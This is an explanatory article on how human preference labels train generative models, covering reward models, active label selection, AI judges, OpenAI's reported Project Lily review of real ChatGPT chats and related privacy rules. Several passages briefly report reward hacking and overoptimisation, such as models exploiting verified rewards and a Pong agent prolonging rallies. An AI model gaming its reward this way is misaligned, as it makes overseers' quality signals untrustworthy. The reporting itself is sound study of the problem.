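# Human annotation and retraining cycles for generative models

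## How human judgements enter the training of a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other media in response to a prompt. The chatbots ChatGPT and Claude run on generative models of text, and Midjourney generates images. Companies first train such a model on a very large amount of existing material. Then they ask people which of the model's outputs they prefer and train it further on those judgements. They release the new version, generate new outputs with it and ask people again. Each full pass through this loop is called a round.

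### From predicting text to answering people

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next one. It produces a whole answer by repeating this prediction one token at a time, as Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, sets these probabilities by having the model predict the next token across a vast body of text, much of it from the web. A pretrained model is good at continuing a document, but the continuation may not help the person who typed the prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions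 helpfully and safely.

The simplest way to bring human judgements into training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model trains to imitate them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes two flaws in this training objective. It does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as the wrong choice between two synonyms. It also pushes the model to reproduce weak demonstrations along with strong ones.

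A developer shows someone two outputs for the same prompt and records which one that person prefers. This record is called a preference pair. In *Preference Data*, Lambert argues that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, and he counts this among the main reasons the method works at all. He notes that even when both answers are wrong, a model can still learn from a careful label that marks the less wrong of the two.

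Engineers call the model in training the policy, a word from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. For a text model, the policy is a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Training moves probability away from some answers and towards others, without editing any particular answer.

### One prompt through the loop

In an invented example, a user asks a model, "My landlord has kept my deposit. What can I do?" The developer samples two answers from the current policy. Answer A suggests asking the landlord in writing for an itemised list of deductions, and asks which country the tenant lives in. Answer B is confident and neatly laid out, but says a landlord must return the money within thirty days, which is true only in some places. An annotator, whom the developer pays to judge outputs under written guidelines, prefers A.

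One label about one deposit is of little use by itself, since the model may never meet that exact prompt again. Developers therefore collect thousands of pairs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. To turn two such numbers into a prediction about a person's choice, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

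P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 in A's favour predicts that A wins about 73% of the time, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other. Adding the same number to every score changes no prediction, which let Stiennon and colleagues shift their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

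If the untrained reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.9, it predicts a 38% chance that the annotator picks A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. Here the annotator picked A, so the loss is 0.97. Training adjusts the model to reduce the combined loss over all the pairs. If the trained model scores A at 1.3 and B at 0.3, it predicts a 73% chance of A, and the loss for this pair is 0.31. The calculation doesn't include the annotator's reasons, so whether the model learns to prefer answers that ask where the tenant lives or answers with a plain layout depends on what the other pairs have in common.

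In practice, reward models are far from perfect at predicting which outputs annotators will prefer. Those that Ouyang and colleagues tested were right 72% of the time for annotators in their training data and 70% of the time for other annotators.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy generates answers to a large batch of prompts, the reward model scores them in place of the annotator, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Because nobody has to read these answers during training, a limited number of labels can guide a large amount of training.

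It is also why the policy needs a leash. Left alone, it would drift towards whatever text earns the highest number, including text unlike anything an annotator ever judged. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt and y the answer, π_SFT is the probability of that answer under the model before reinforcement learning, π_RL is its probability now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made answer A ten times as likely as it was, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer forfeits 0.23 of its reward. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for the term: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single type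 of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model trained. (Other routes from labels to behaviour exist, among them direct preference optimisation, which does without a separate reward model, and rejection sampling, in which the policy imitates its own best-scoring answers.)

Next the developer evaluates the new policy, typically by asking people to compare its answers with the old policy's on prompts that weren't used in training, and decides whether to release it. After a release, users send in new prompts, which the developer can sample for the next round of training. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, the model that Ouyang and colleagues describe. Most of its prompts came from customers trying an earlier InstructGPT on a public test page, where they repeatedly saw a notice that their data might be used for training. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that labelling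 and training can alternate continuously, but most of their comparison data came from the supervised models and only some from the later policies.

### What each kind of judge can see

The annotator who chose answer A saw the prompt and both answers, and she could have checked the thirty-day claim if her guidelines asked for that. She did not know where the tenant lived or what he had already tried. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their annotators, who had not written the prompts, could misunderstand what users meant. At one stage they also asked annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions that annotators could answer from the output itself, such as whether it contained violent content.

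The tenant knows his country and his purpose, and a few weeks later he knows whether the letter worked. Little of this reaches the company, which usually receives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a choice between two answers or, with an image generator, the picture the user picked from a set. Lambert says that image generator companies use these picks for fine-tuning. Chatbot users' choices may be used for training or only for comparing models, depending on the application. Users can also lack the knowledge to judge accuracy. The tenant asked because he did not know the rule, so he may well find answer B more useful because of its false deadline.

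An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts with a list of criteria and asks for a verdict. It can grade far more answers than a team of annotators, but it sees only the text. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of how AI agents should repair damage they have done on a computer, points out that a person and a model given the same criteria may still weigh them differently from case to case. The prompted model has to infer the weights from what it learned in pretraining, while a reward model learns them from people's recorded choices. In the deposit case, the list could include both "be accurate" and "be direct", and the verdict would depend on which counts for more.

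### Origins, 2017 to 2022

The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed contractors pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which behaviour was better. Each answer typically took three to five seconds. The reward model trained on these answers while the agent trained against the reward model's latest estimate. People judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. On eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agent close to the performance it reached with the true score. The games were harder, and with 5,500 human comparisons the agent never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no ready-made score, with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

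"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" modified the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for rater error. It assumed a 10% chance that a rater answered at random, so the predicted probability of a choice could never exceed 95%, however wide the gap in scores between the two options.

A side experiment by Christiano and colleagues provides the earliest argument for collecting human feedback in a cycle rather than in a single pass. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent later moved into situations that the labels did not cover, and the reward model captured only part of the true goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that human feedback has to be collected throughout training.

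Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts. They sent annotators comparisons in large batches, retraining after each batch on all the labels so far, and released 64,832 comparisons. In an earlier OpenAI project, annotators had rated the summaries highly but researchers had not, so the team coached its annotators closely and kept checking that they agreed with the researchers. Judges preferred the summaries of a model trained on this feedback, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained by imitation alone, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from the feedback models' longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about 5%, but judges still preferred the summaries of the team's larger feedback model, with 6.7 billion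 parameters, to the references about 65% of the time.

With InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues extended training on human feedback from one task to almost any kind of instruction. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for the supervised stage, which used some 13,000 prompts, and ranked outputs for another 33,000. The reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks meant to be answered only from the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training on preferences also lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public language benchmarks, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some pretraining data back in.

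### What people still label

Since late 2024, automatic checks have replaced human judgements as the source of much of the reward used in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The checker extracts the final number and compares it with 77. For code, the checker runs tests. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models trained successfully this way at scale, and the rest of the industry followed. A checker costs almost nothing to run, gives the same verdict every time and, as the practical training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) remarks, cannot be swayed by flattery. These advantages hold only where passing the check means the task has been done properly, and *Reliable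 and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, notes that models trained on verified rewards still learn to exploit them.

No program can check the answer about the deposit. Although *What Broke & Why* is almost entirely about checkable rewards, it says that open-ended helpfulness mostly falls outside them and needs a learned reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an openly released model, describes task-specific checkers for problems with verifiable answers and a reward model trained on curated preference pairs for everything else. According to Lambert, reasoning models in general still use large amounts of RLHF. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents Bradley-Terry as the common model of preference data and describes such data as slow and expensive to collect at scale.

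The procedure around the labels has changed much more. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace it from InstructGPT's single sequence of steps to 2026 recipes in which a developer trains several specialist models, such as for mathematics or coding, and then trains one general model to match them. Human preferences may now influence the released model through a specialist that users never interact with.

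Developers' own documents show that people are still involved. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", the last of which means trying to provoke the model into bad behaviour. The company's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the material used in reinforcement learning. Outsiders do not know how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much comes from AI judges. Lambert reports that most of the other human effort now goes into writing the prompts, which determine the topics a model trains on, and into tasks at the limit of what the models can do.

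## Choosing which outputs people label

A model in public use produces far more answers than people can judge. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and its developer employs 100 annotators who each compare one pair of answers every two minutes. In an eight-hour day they make 24,000 comparisons, enough to cover about one conversation in forty. Labels are also expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for preference data costs about $500,000, and expects the buyer to throw out a good part of the early deliveries. The developer therefore has to choose which outputs to label, and that choice limits what the reward model can learn.

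### From traffic to a pair of answers

Developers first filter conversations for private details. The tenant who asks about his deposit may paste in his name, his address and his whole lease. Software can find and mask such details, or drop the conversation altogether. Sometimes the developer isn't allowed to look at the data at all. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes firms that fine-tune models for business customers without full access to the customer's data, which only the customer's own specialists can read. A safety filter then picks out conversations on subjects such as suicide or weapons, which the developer can remove or pass to specially trained reviewers. Even when filtering works, it can remove information that annotators need. If the software masks the tenant's country along with his address, an annotator can no longer tell whether the thirty-day deadline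 in answer B is right.

Many tenants will have asked the same question in slightly different words. A developer can find these near-duplicates by turning each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The developer can then keep one prompt from each tight cluster. This reduces the number of labels needed, but the developer no longer knows how common each question is unless they record how many prompts were in its cluster.

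Next comes sampling by topic, language and length. If 2% of conversations are in Portuguese, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 200 of them, which may be too few to reveal a fault that appears only in Portuguese. The developer can take 1,000 instead, and count each as a fifth of a conversation when estimating how the model does overall. Long conversations need a quota of their own, because some faults appear only after many turns and a sample of single questions would miss them. (Meta also samples its chat traffic for training, as a later section describes.)

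The developer then needs at least two answers to each prompt. The answer the user received may come from an older model, and Lambert reports that labels work best on outputs from the current family of models, so the developer usually generates new ones. A model that always picks the most probable next token would give the same answer twice. In the Google DeepMind study *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), the model instead chose among the five most probable tokens at each step. The answers can still be too similar to compare. Lambert shows a pair ChatGPT offered him that were so close in content that his choice would have been mostly noise.

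*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 30 openly available models. The answers vary widely in quality, but many contain mistakes that the model being trained would never make. Thirty answers to one prompt can form 435 pairs, and the budget may cover labeling only one of them.

### How active learning picks a pair

In active learning, the model being trained helps to choose the examples that people label next. The simplest version, uncertainty sampling, picks the pairs whose outcome the reward model finds hardest to predict. Entropy measures this in bits:

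H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pair of answers carries 1 bit of uncertainty if the predicted probability that the annotator picks answer A is 50%, and about 0.47 bits if it is 90%. A label for the 50% pair should therefore be worth roughly twice as much as one for the 90% pair. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the same intuition, that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and therefore informative to label.

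But a reward model can predict 50% for two different reasons. Its training data may include no pairs about tenancy law, in which case a few labels would improve its predictions considerably. Or people may disagree, say over whether a sympathetic opening is kind or a waste of time, in which case more labels will split the same way. (A later section covers what a model should learn from genuine disagreement.) Uncertainty sampling treats the two cases alike and can spend much of the labeling budget on the second. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement between annotators at only 60% to 75%, so there is a real risk of spending the budget this way.

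An ensemble offers a way to separate the cases. The developer trains several reward models on the same labels from different random starting points, and looks for pairs on which they contradict one another. Melo and colleagues score a pair by

U = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

Suppose four reward models predict which output people will prefer in each of two pairs. On the first pair, two models give A a 90% chance and two give it 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which has 1 bit of uncertainty, while each model alone has only 0.47 bits, so the ensemble score U is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. On the second pair, all four models predict 50%, so U is 1 − 1 = 0. Plain uncertainty sampling would rate the pairs equally. Sampling by U selects the first pair, where a label will show which models are wrong, and skips the second, where all the models already predict even odds.

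U estimates how much the developer would learn about the reward model's parameters from a label. Choosing examples by this expected information is older than language models. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) reported clear gains over random choice on small datasets. The method works less well at scale, because developers send out pairs for labelling in large batches, and the thousand pairs with the highest U may be a thousand versions of one question. Melo and colleagues therefore added a bonus for prompts whose embeddings lie far from those already chosen. Models in an ensemble can also make the same mistake, because they are trained on the same labels. If all four assign a high probability to the answer with a made-up deadline being better, U is close to zero and the pair stays unlabelled.

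Statisticians approach the problem as the design of an experiment, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets it out in those terms. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and z is the list of differences between the features of A and those of B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, one label then contributes the following information about the weights:

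I = p(1 − p) z zᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a pair predicted at 50% and 0.09 for a pair predicted at 90%, so it favours pairs with predictions near 50%. The second factor, z zᵀ, depends on how the two answers differ. If they are nearly identical, z is close to zero and the label adds almost no information, even if the prediction is 50%. A D-optimal design chooses the set of pairs whose combined information matrix has the largest determinant, which makes the range of plausible weights as small as possible. Real reward models are deep networks, not weighted sums, and according to the survey, nobody has fully studied how well such approximations carry over to them.

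The survey also covers choosing which annotator to ask. It gives each annotator j a reliability βⱼ that multiplies the difference in reward between two answers. When that difference is 1, an annotator with β = 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. For the deposit question, asking one housing lawyer could be better than asking several generalists.

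However, some uncertainty is not worth removing, such as a reward model's uncertainty about how to rank two bad answers that the policy would hardly ever give. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting without prompts, that some well-known strategies explore inefficiently, and proposes targeting the uncertainty that matters most for improving the policy.

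### Active against random selection

These methods have had mixed success against drawing pairs at random, which takes almost no computation. According to Melo and colleagues, an early attempt to apply the expected-information score to language models showed no benefit. Their own version, with the bonus for variety, needed 33% fewer labels than random choice on one set of Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on one set of news summaries. Those labels came from people, which is rare in this literature. *ActiveDPO* (2025) also reported higher win rates than other selection strategies, mainly in the last few iterations.

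In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the most direct recent test, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent advantage for active selection over random selection. They trained four small models, of up to 7 billion parameters, on pairs drawn from each model's own current outputs. The active method first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the widest gap in implied reward. Each comparison used the same labelling budget and three random seeds. In the harmlessness tests with one strong reward model as judge, the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 61.5% of the time with active selection and 60.9% with random. With GPT-5-mini as judge, it did so 66.4% of the time with active selection and 85.1% with random.

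Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With random pairs, its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.55 points under one judge and varied hugely between seeds, whereas active selection kept it steady. In one collapsed run, Gemma-2B returned only empty answers, and the judge still preferred them to the original model's answers more than 70% of the time. Active selection also took about three minutes per cycle, 20 times as long as the nine seconds for random selection, and Oh and colleagues count this heavily against it. With paid annotators, three minutes of computing would cost little compared with the labels, so the flat win rates are stronger evidence against active selection.

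Melikidze and colleagues found large gains from pairs that uncertainty sampling would tend to avoid. They compared nine ways of choosing a pair from their 30 answers, and trained a reward model and a chatbot on each resulting dataset. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. They estimate that differences below 0.8 points for the chatbot and 2 points for the reward model could be due to chance.

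| How the pair was chosen | Chatbot, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| One likely good, one likely bad, with some randomness (DRTS) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Always the same large and small model (DeltaQwen) | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Chatbots trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of the wide-gap pairs did better than those trained on 60,000 random ones. The researchers attribute this to the clear contrast, which they say gives a cleaner lesson than a comparison of two similar answers. The best pair therefore depends on its use, because a near-tie may improve an estimate of what people want but still be poor material for training a chatbot. However, much of the chatbots' gain came from a benchmark judged by a language model, where DRTS added 25.9 points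 and random selection added 7.7.

Oh and colleagues also looked for wide gaps but found no benefit, most likely because of the pool of answers. Thirty models of very different sizes produce both excellent and terrible answers, whereas several samples from one model tend to be similar in quality. A developer labelling the current policy's outputs is sampling from one model.

Asghari and colleagues claim the largest reduction in labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched the performance of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Their method combines active selection with continuous updates to both the reward model and the policy, whereas the ordinary RLHF baseline used only labels on outputs from the starting model. Updating as labels arrive improves results even without active selection, so the tenfold gain isn't due to selection alone. Their much-quoted thousandfold gain at a million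 labels is an extrapolation.

In all three of these 2026 studies, models supplied the labels. In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained on human feedback made the choices, and it follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which real people do not. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested both artificial and human labels. Its main experiments, on simulated control tasks, used artificial labels that always favored the option with the higher true reward. When the researchers switched to labels from a crowd of human annotators, none of the active methods beat its random counterpart. For a developer with human annotators and one current model, random selection within sensible quotas is still a reasonable default.

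### Dividing labels between people and AI judges

A developer can also save human effort by letting an AI judge label most pairs and sending people the rest. Xu and colleagues' method, RLTHF, does this in rounds. GPT-4o first labels every pair. The developer trains a reward model on those labels, then uses it to score both answers in each pair. The margin is the score of the answer GPT-4o chose minus the score of the one it rejected. A label with a large positive margin fits the pattern of the others and is probably right, while one with a margin near or below zero is likely an error. The method automatically flips the labels with the most negative margins, and people check the labels with the next-lowest margins. The developer then trains the next reward model on the human corrections, each repeated four times to give it more weight, and on the AI labels that seem most reliable.

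Xu and colleagues tested RLTHF on two public datasets. On 161,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate. With human labels for 6% of the dataset, or about 9,700 pairs, the reward model reached 89.6%. On 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen corrections on the first dataset and 5.3 times as large on the second. The gains also depended on repeating the human corrections and leaving out doubtful AI labels. In a test that started from a weaker AI judge, five rounds raised accuracy on the first dataset from 75.0% to 87.7% with both steps, but only to 75.8% with neither.

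These accuracies are weak evidence of how well the method would match real annotators, because no annotator took part. Whenever the method required a human label, the researchers looked it up in a dataset they had already altered. They had trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed every label that contradicted its predictions, 25% of them in the first dataset and 20% in the second. They wanted to remove human error, and chatbots trained on the altered labels performed better. But the reversals also removed judgements that are hard for a reward model to learn, including some on which people may simply have differed. The 89.6% accuracy was measured against these altered labels, whereas InstructGPT's reward models predicted real annotators' choices about 72% of the time.

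RLTHF selects individual pairs for people to label. In 2024, Miranda and colleagues had instead proposed a learned router that chooses a mixture of human and AI labels. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture, then searched for the mixture with the highest predicted performance.

People can also give fewer but more detailed judgements. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had an expert write a critique of an output and then score it. A cheaper model learned to grade as the expert did and supplied the rewards for training. The researchers periodically paused training to collect critiques of the policy's newest outputs and update the grader. They did this to counter overoptimisation, in which the grader's scores keep rising while the expert's opinion of the outputs falls.

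Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI safety research. They measured each method's improvement as a percentage of the improvement they got when the expert scored every training output. Fine-tuning the grader on written critiques achieved 100% for Haiku with a tenth as many expert judgements. For Qwen, it achieved 100% with a third as many and about 80% with a twentieth. Putting the expert's guidance into the grader's prompt took fewer resources but achieved only about 35% for each model, and for Haiku an unassisted grader did just as well. Training the grader on the expert's scores alone, without the critiques, led to overoptimisation within 200 training steps.

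The expert in this study was a model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the research plans, so none of the labels came from people. Ye and Benton chose this setup as a scaled-down analogy for people supervising a stronger system, and acknowledge that it simplifies real experts' preferences. They also tried sending the expert the outputs on which the grader's scores varied most, or those on which the grader and expert disagreed most. Neither method made the grader agree with the expert more closely than random selection did, even though the second relied on knowing the expert's scores in advance, which would not be possible in practice.

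### What the sample leaves out

A fault that never enters the sample gets no label, and retraining has no direct way to correct it. RLTHF, for example, can steer people away from a fault. Suppose GPT-4o, as the judge, consistently prefers legal answers that state deadlines confidently. The reward model would learn this as a strong pattern, so the mistaken labels would get large positive margins and be grouped with the pairs that look most reliable. Xu and colleagues have people check that group, but only with a sample of less than 0.1% of the data, meant to catch a judge that is badly wrong in general. This check would probably miss a narrow error in tenancy law.

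The DeltaQwen pairs in the table always came from the same two models. A reward model trained on them improved by only 10 points, compared with 27.8 for random pairs, and Melikidze and colleagues blame this lack of variety for the smaller gain.

Choosing prompts for their difficulty also distorts measured performance. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's traffic is hard, and the model answers 95% of ordinary prompts and 60% of hard ones well. It succeeds on 93% of all traffic, but on only 77.5% of a labelled sample in which half the prompts are hard. If retraining then raises the hard score to 70% and lowers the ordinary score to 92%, the success rate rises to 81% on the sample but falls to 91% across all traffic, so a developer who looked only at the sample would release the worse model.

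If the labeled items don't reflect real traffic, the remedy is to weight each item by how common its kind is in that traffic, or to reserve part of the labeling budget for a random sample. Weights work only for kinds of conversation that could have been selected. If a privacy filter drops every message containing an address, it also removes many questions about leases, and no later adjustment can show whether the model answers those questions well.

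## How annotators produce a label

After a developer has chosen a prompt and some answers to it, an annotator opens them in a labelling tool, reads the guidelines and records a judgement. The form of the label determines how much of that judgement is available for training. For example, an annotator comparing two answers to a tenant's question may notice that one gives a deadline that applies only in some places, but she can't record this if the tool only lets her pick an answer.

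### What each form of label records

A pairwise choice is quick to make, but it records only which of two outputs the annotator preferred, not why or by how much.

A graded scale also records how strong the preference is. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows a five-point scale, on which 1 means A is much better, 3 means they tie and 5 means B is much better. In its early work on Claude, Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which rules out a tie, but reduced the ratings to a choice between A and B when it trained the reward model. To use the strength of a preference, a trainer can require a wider gap in scores when the preference is strong. In the deposit example, the trained reward model put A ahead by 1 point, for a loss of 0.31. If the annotator marked A as much better and the trainer subtracts a margin of 1 from the gap, the loss becomes 0.69 and training keeps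 pushing the two scores apart.

Annotators can also rate each answer separately, but some people are stricter than others. Suppose one annotator rates three answers 3, 5 and 6, and another rates them 4, 6 and 7. They rank the answers identically even though they rate each one differently. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary information. Developers can turn ratings into rankings by pairing an annotator's top-rated answer with one she rated lower.

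An annotator can label a specific passage in an answer, for example by highlighting the words "within thirty days" and tagging them as false. The trainer can then penalise only those words, although such labels are more complicated to collect.

The annotator could instead rewrite answer B to tell the tenant that the deadline depends on where he lives. The new version can serve as an example for supervised fine-tuning. It also forms a preference pair with the original. Because the two differ only in the faulty sentence, the reward model has little else to learn from the comparison. But rewriting takes longer than choosing, and the annotator wrote the corrected sentence, so the pair is no longer purely on-policy data.

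A written critique explains a judgement but doesn't supply a better answer. For example, an annotator might write, "B states a local rule as if it applied everywhere." No formula can use that sentence directly, so the developer needs a second model to learn from it. Ye and Benton's grader, described earlier, needed critiques as well as scores to avoid early overoptimisation.

A rubric divides the judgement into criteria, and the annotator scores each one. Suppose response A gets 4 for accuracy and 2 for directness, while response B gets 1 and 4. With equal weights A wins 6 to 5, but if directness counts double, B wins 9 to 8. The developer can change the weights later without paying for new labels. In a pairwise choice, each annotator applies her own weights, which the developer never sees.

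### Finished conversations and live ones

Annotators usually judge answers to the last message in a conversation. They can also chat with the model and choose between two answers at every turn, with the conversation continuing from the chosen answer. Ten turns yield ten preference pairs, each with the earlier turns as context. Lambert warns that splitting conversations up this way can bias the training data. For instance, a ten-turn chat about a single lease would count as much as ten separate questions.

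In a live chat, the annotator can see whether the model recovers when she corrects it. But she is judging replies to her own messages, and may favour the answer that agrees with her. Lambert asks whether one person should write the prompts and another choose between the answers, a question he says the researcher John Schulman inspired. Splitting the work this way is hard in a live chat, because the first person could not continue until the second had chosen.

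Someone reading another person's finished conversation has less of a stake in it, but must work out what that person wanted.

### Project Lily

In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. The report, published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September, drew on leaked internal documents and on prompts that the site had seen.

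The reviewers see conversations, sometimes whole ones, without usernames. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a "user memories summary" that they can see above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. In the earlier example of the deposit question, this summary could give the annotator the missing country.

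The reviewer then writes a summary of what the user was trying to accomplish, critiques several versions of the reply and rates them on a scale of one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. The summary can help explain why reviewers disagree. If one writes that the tenant wanted to know his rights and another that he wanted help with a letter, they may rate the same reply differently because they understood the request differently. The ratings can also supply preference pairs. For example, four replies rated 6, 5, 5 and 2 give five pairs with a winner and one tie.

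Much of the guidance concerns style. Reviewers mark replies down for flattery, a patronising tone, too many emojis and "AI-speak". They also check that ChatGPT does not claim human experiences. It may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like", according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Reviewers flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, so answer B could score well despite its deadline. Tom's Hardware reports that safety checks are separate and infers that other teams probably check facts.

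One reviewer, who said the job paid more than $50 an hour, called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. This single account does not show how often the contradictions affected a rating.

### Consent and privacy

A setting called "Improve the model for everyone" makes conversations available for this kind of review. It is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from business, education and healthcare workspaces, or from customers who connect their own software to its models.

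Opting out of training protects only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Even after a user opts out, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can make the entire conversation available for training. For example, if a tenant who had opted out pasted in his lease and then clicked thumbs-down on a bad answer, the lease could become available too. OpenAI can also keep a deleted chat if it has already removed the identifying details and separated the text from the account.

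404 Media asked OpenAI where it had told users that people might read their chats. The company did not answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. Tom's Hardware found that the notice was at least two years old. OpenAI now tells users on its consumer data page that authorised staff and service providers may access their content to improve models, unless they have opted out. Still, a reviewer told Cox that users probably did not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

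In May 2026 four Canadian privacy regulators published an investigation of ChatGPT as it ran on the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They concluded that OpenAI had not obtained valid consent for certain uses of personal information and had not adequately informed people, according to Mondaq's *Canada's OpenAI Findings*. OpenAI told the regulators that it had separated chats from accounts and filtered out some identifying details before training on them, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. In Europe, the Court of Justice ruled in 2025, in a case that did not involve OpenAI, that an organisation must inform people before it passes their data on. Constantin argues that under this ruling the duty applies whether or not a contractor could identify the writer of a chat.

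Before reviewers see a conversation, OpenAI runs it through software that masks personal details. The company has published a version of this model, Privacy Filter, which looks for eight kinds of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI reports that on a public benchmark, the filter found 98% of the personal details, and 94% of what it masked was personal. OpenAI uses a modified version internally, so its results on real chats may differ.

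OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool" and can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references, especially in short texts. A user who says she is the only midwife on a small island has given none of the eight kinds of information the filter detects, but her neighbours would recognise her.

Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review. New users see the choice about training when they sign up, with training already switched on, according to Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*. A copy of Anthropic's privacy policy at ConductAtlas likewise allows training on chats "unless you opt out". The difference from OpenAI's default is therefore smaller than IBTimes Australia suggested when it described Anthropic's review as limited to users who had opted in. Existing users had to choose by 8 October 2025 to continue using Claude,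 according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The company keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise.

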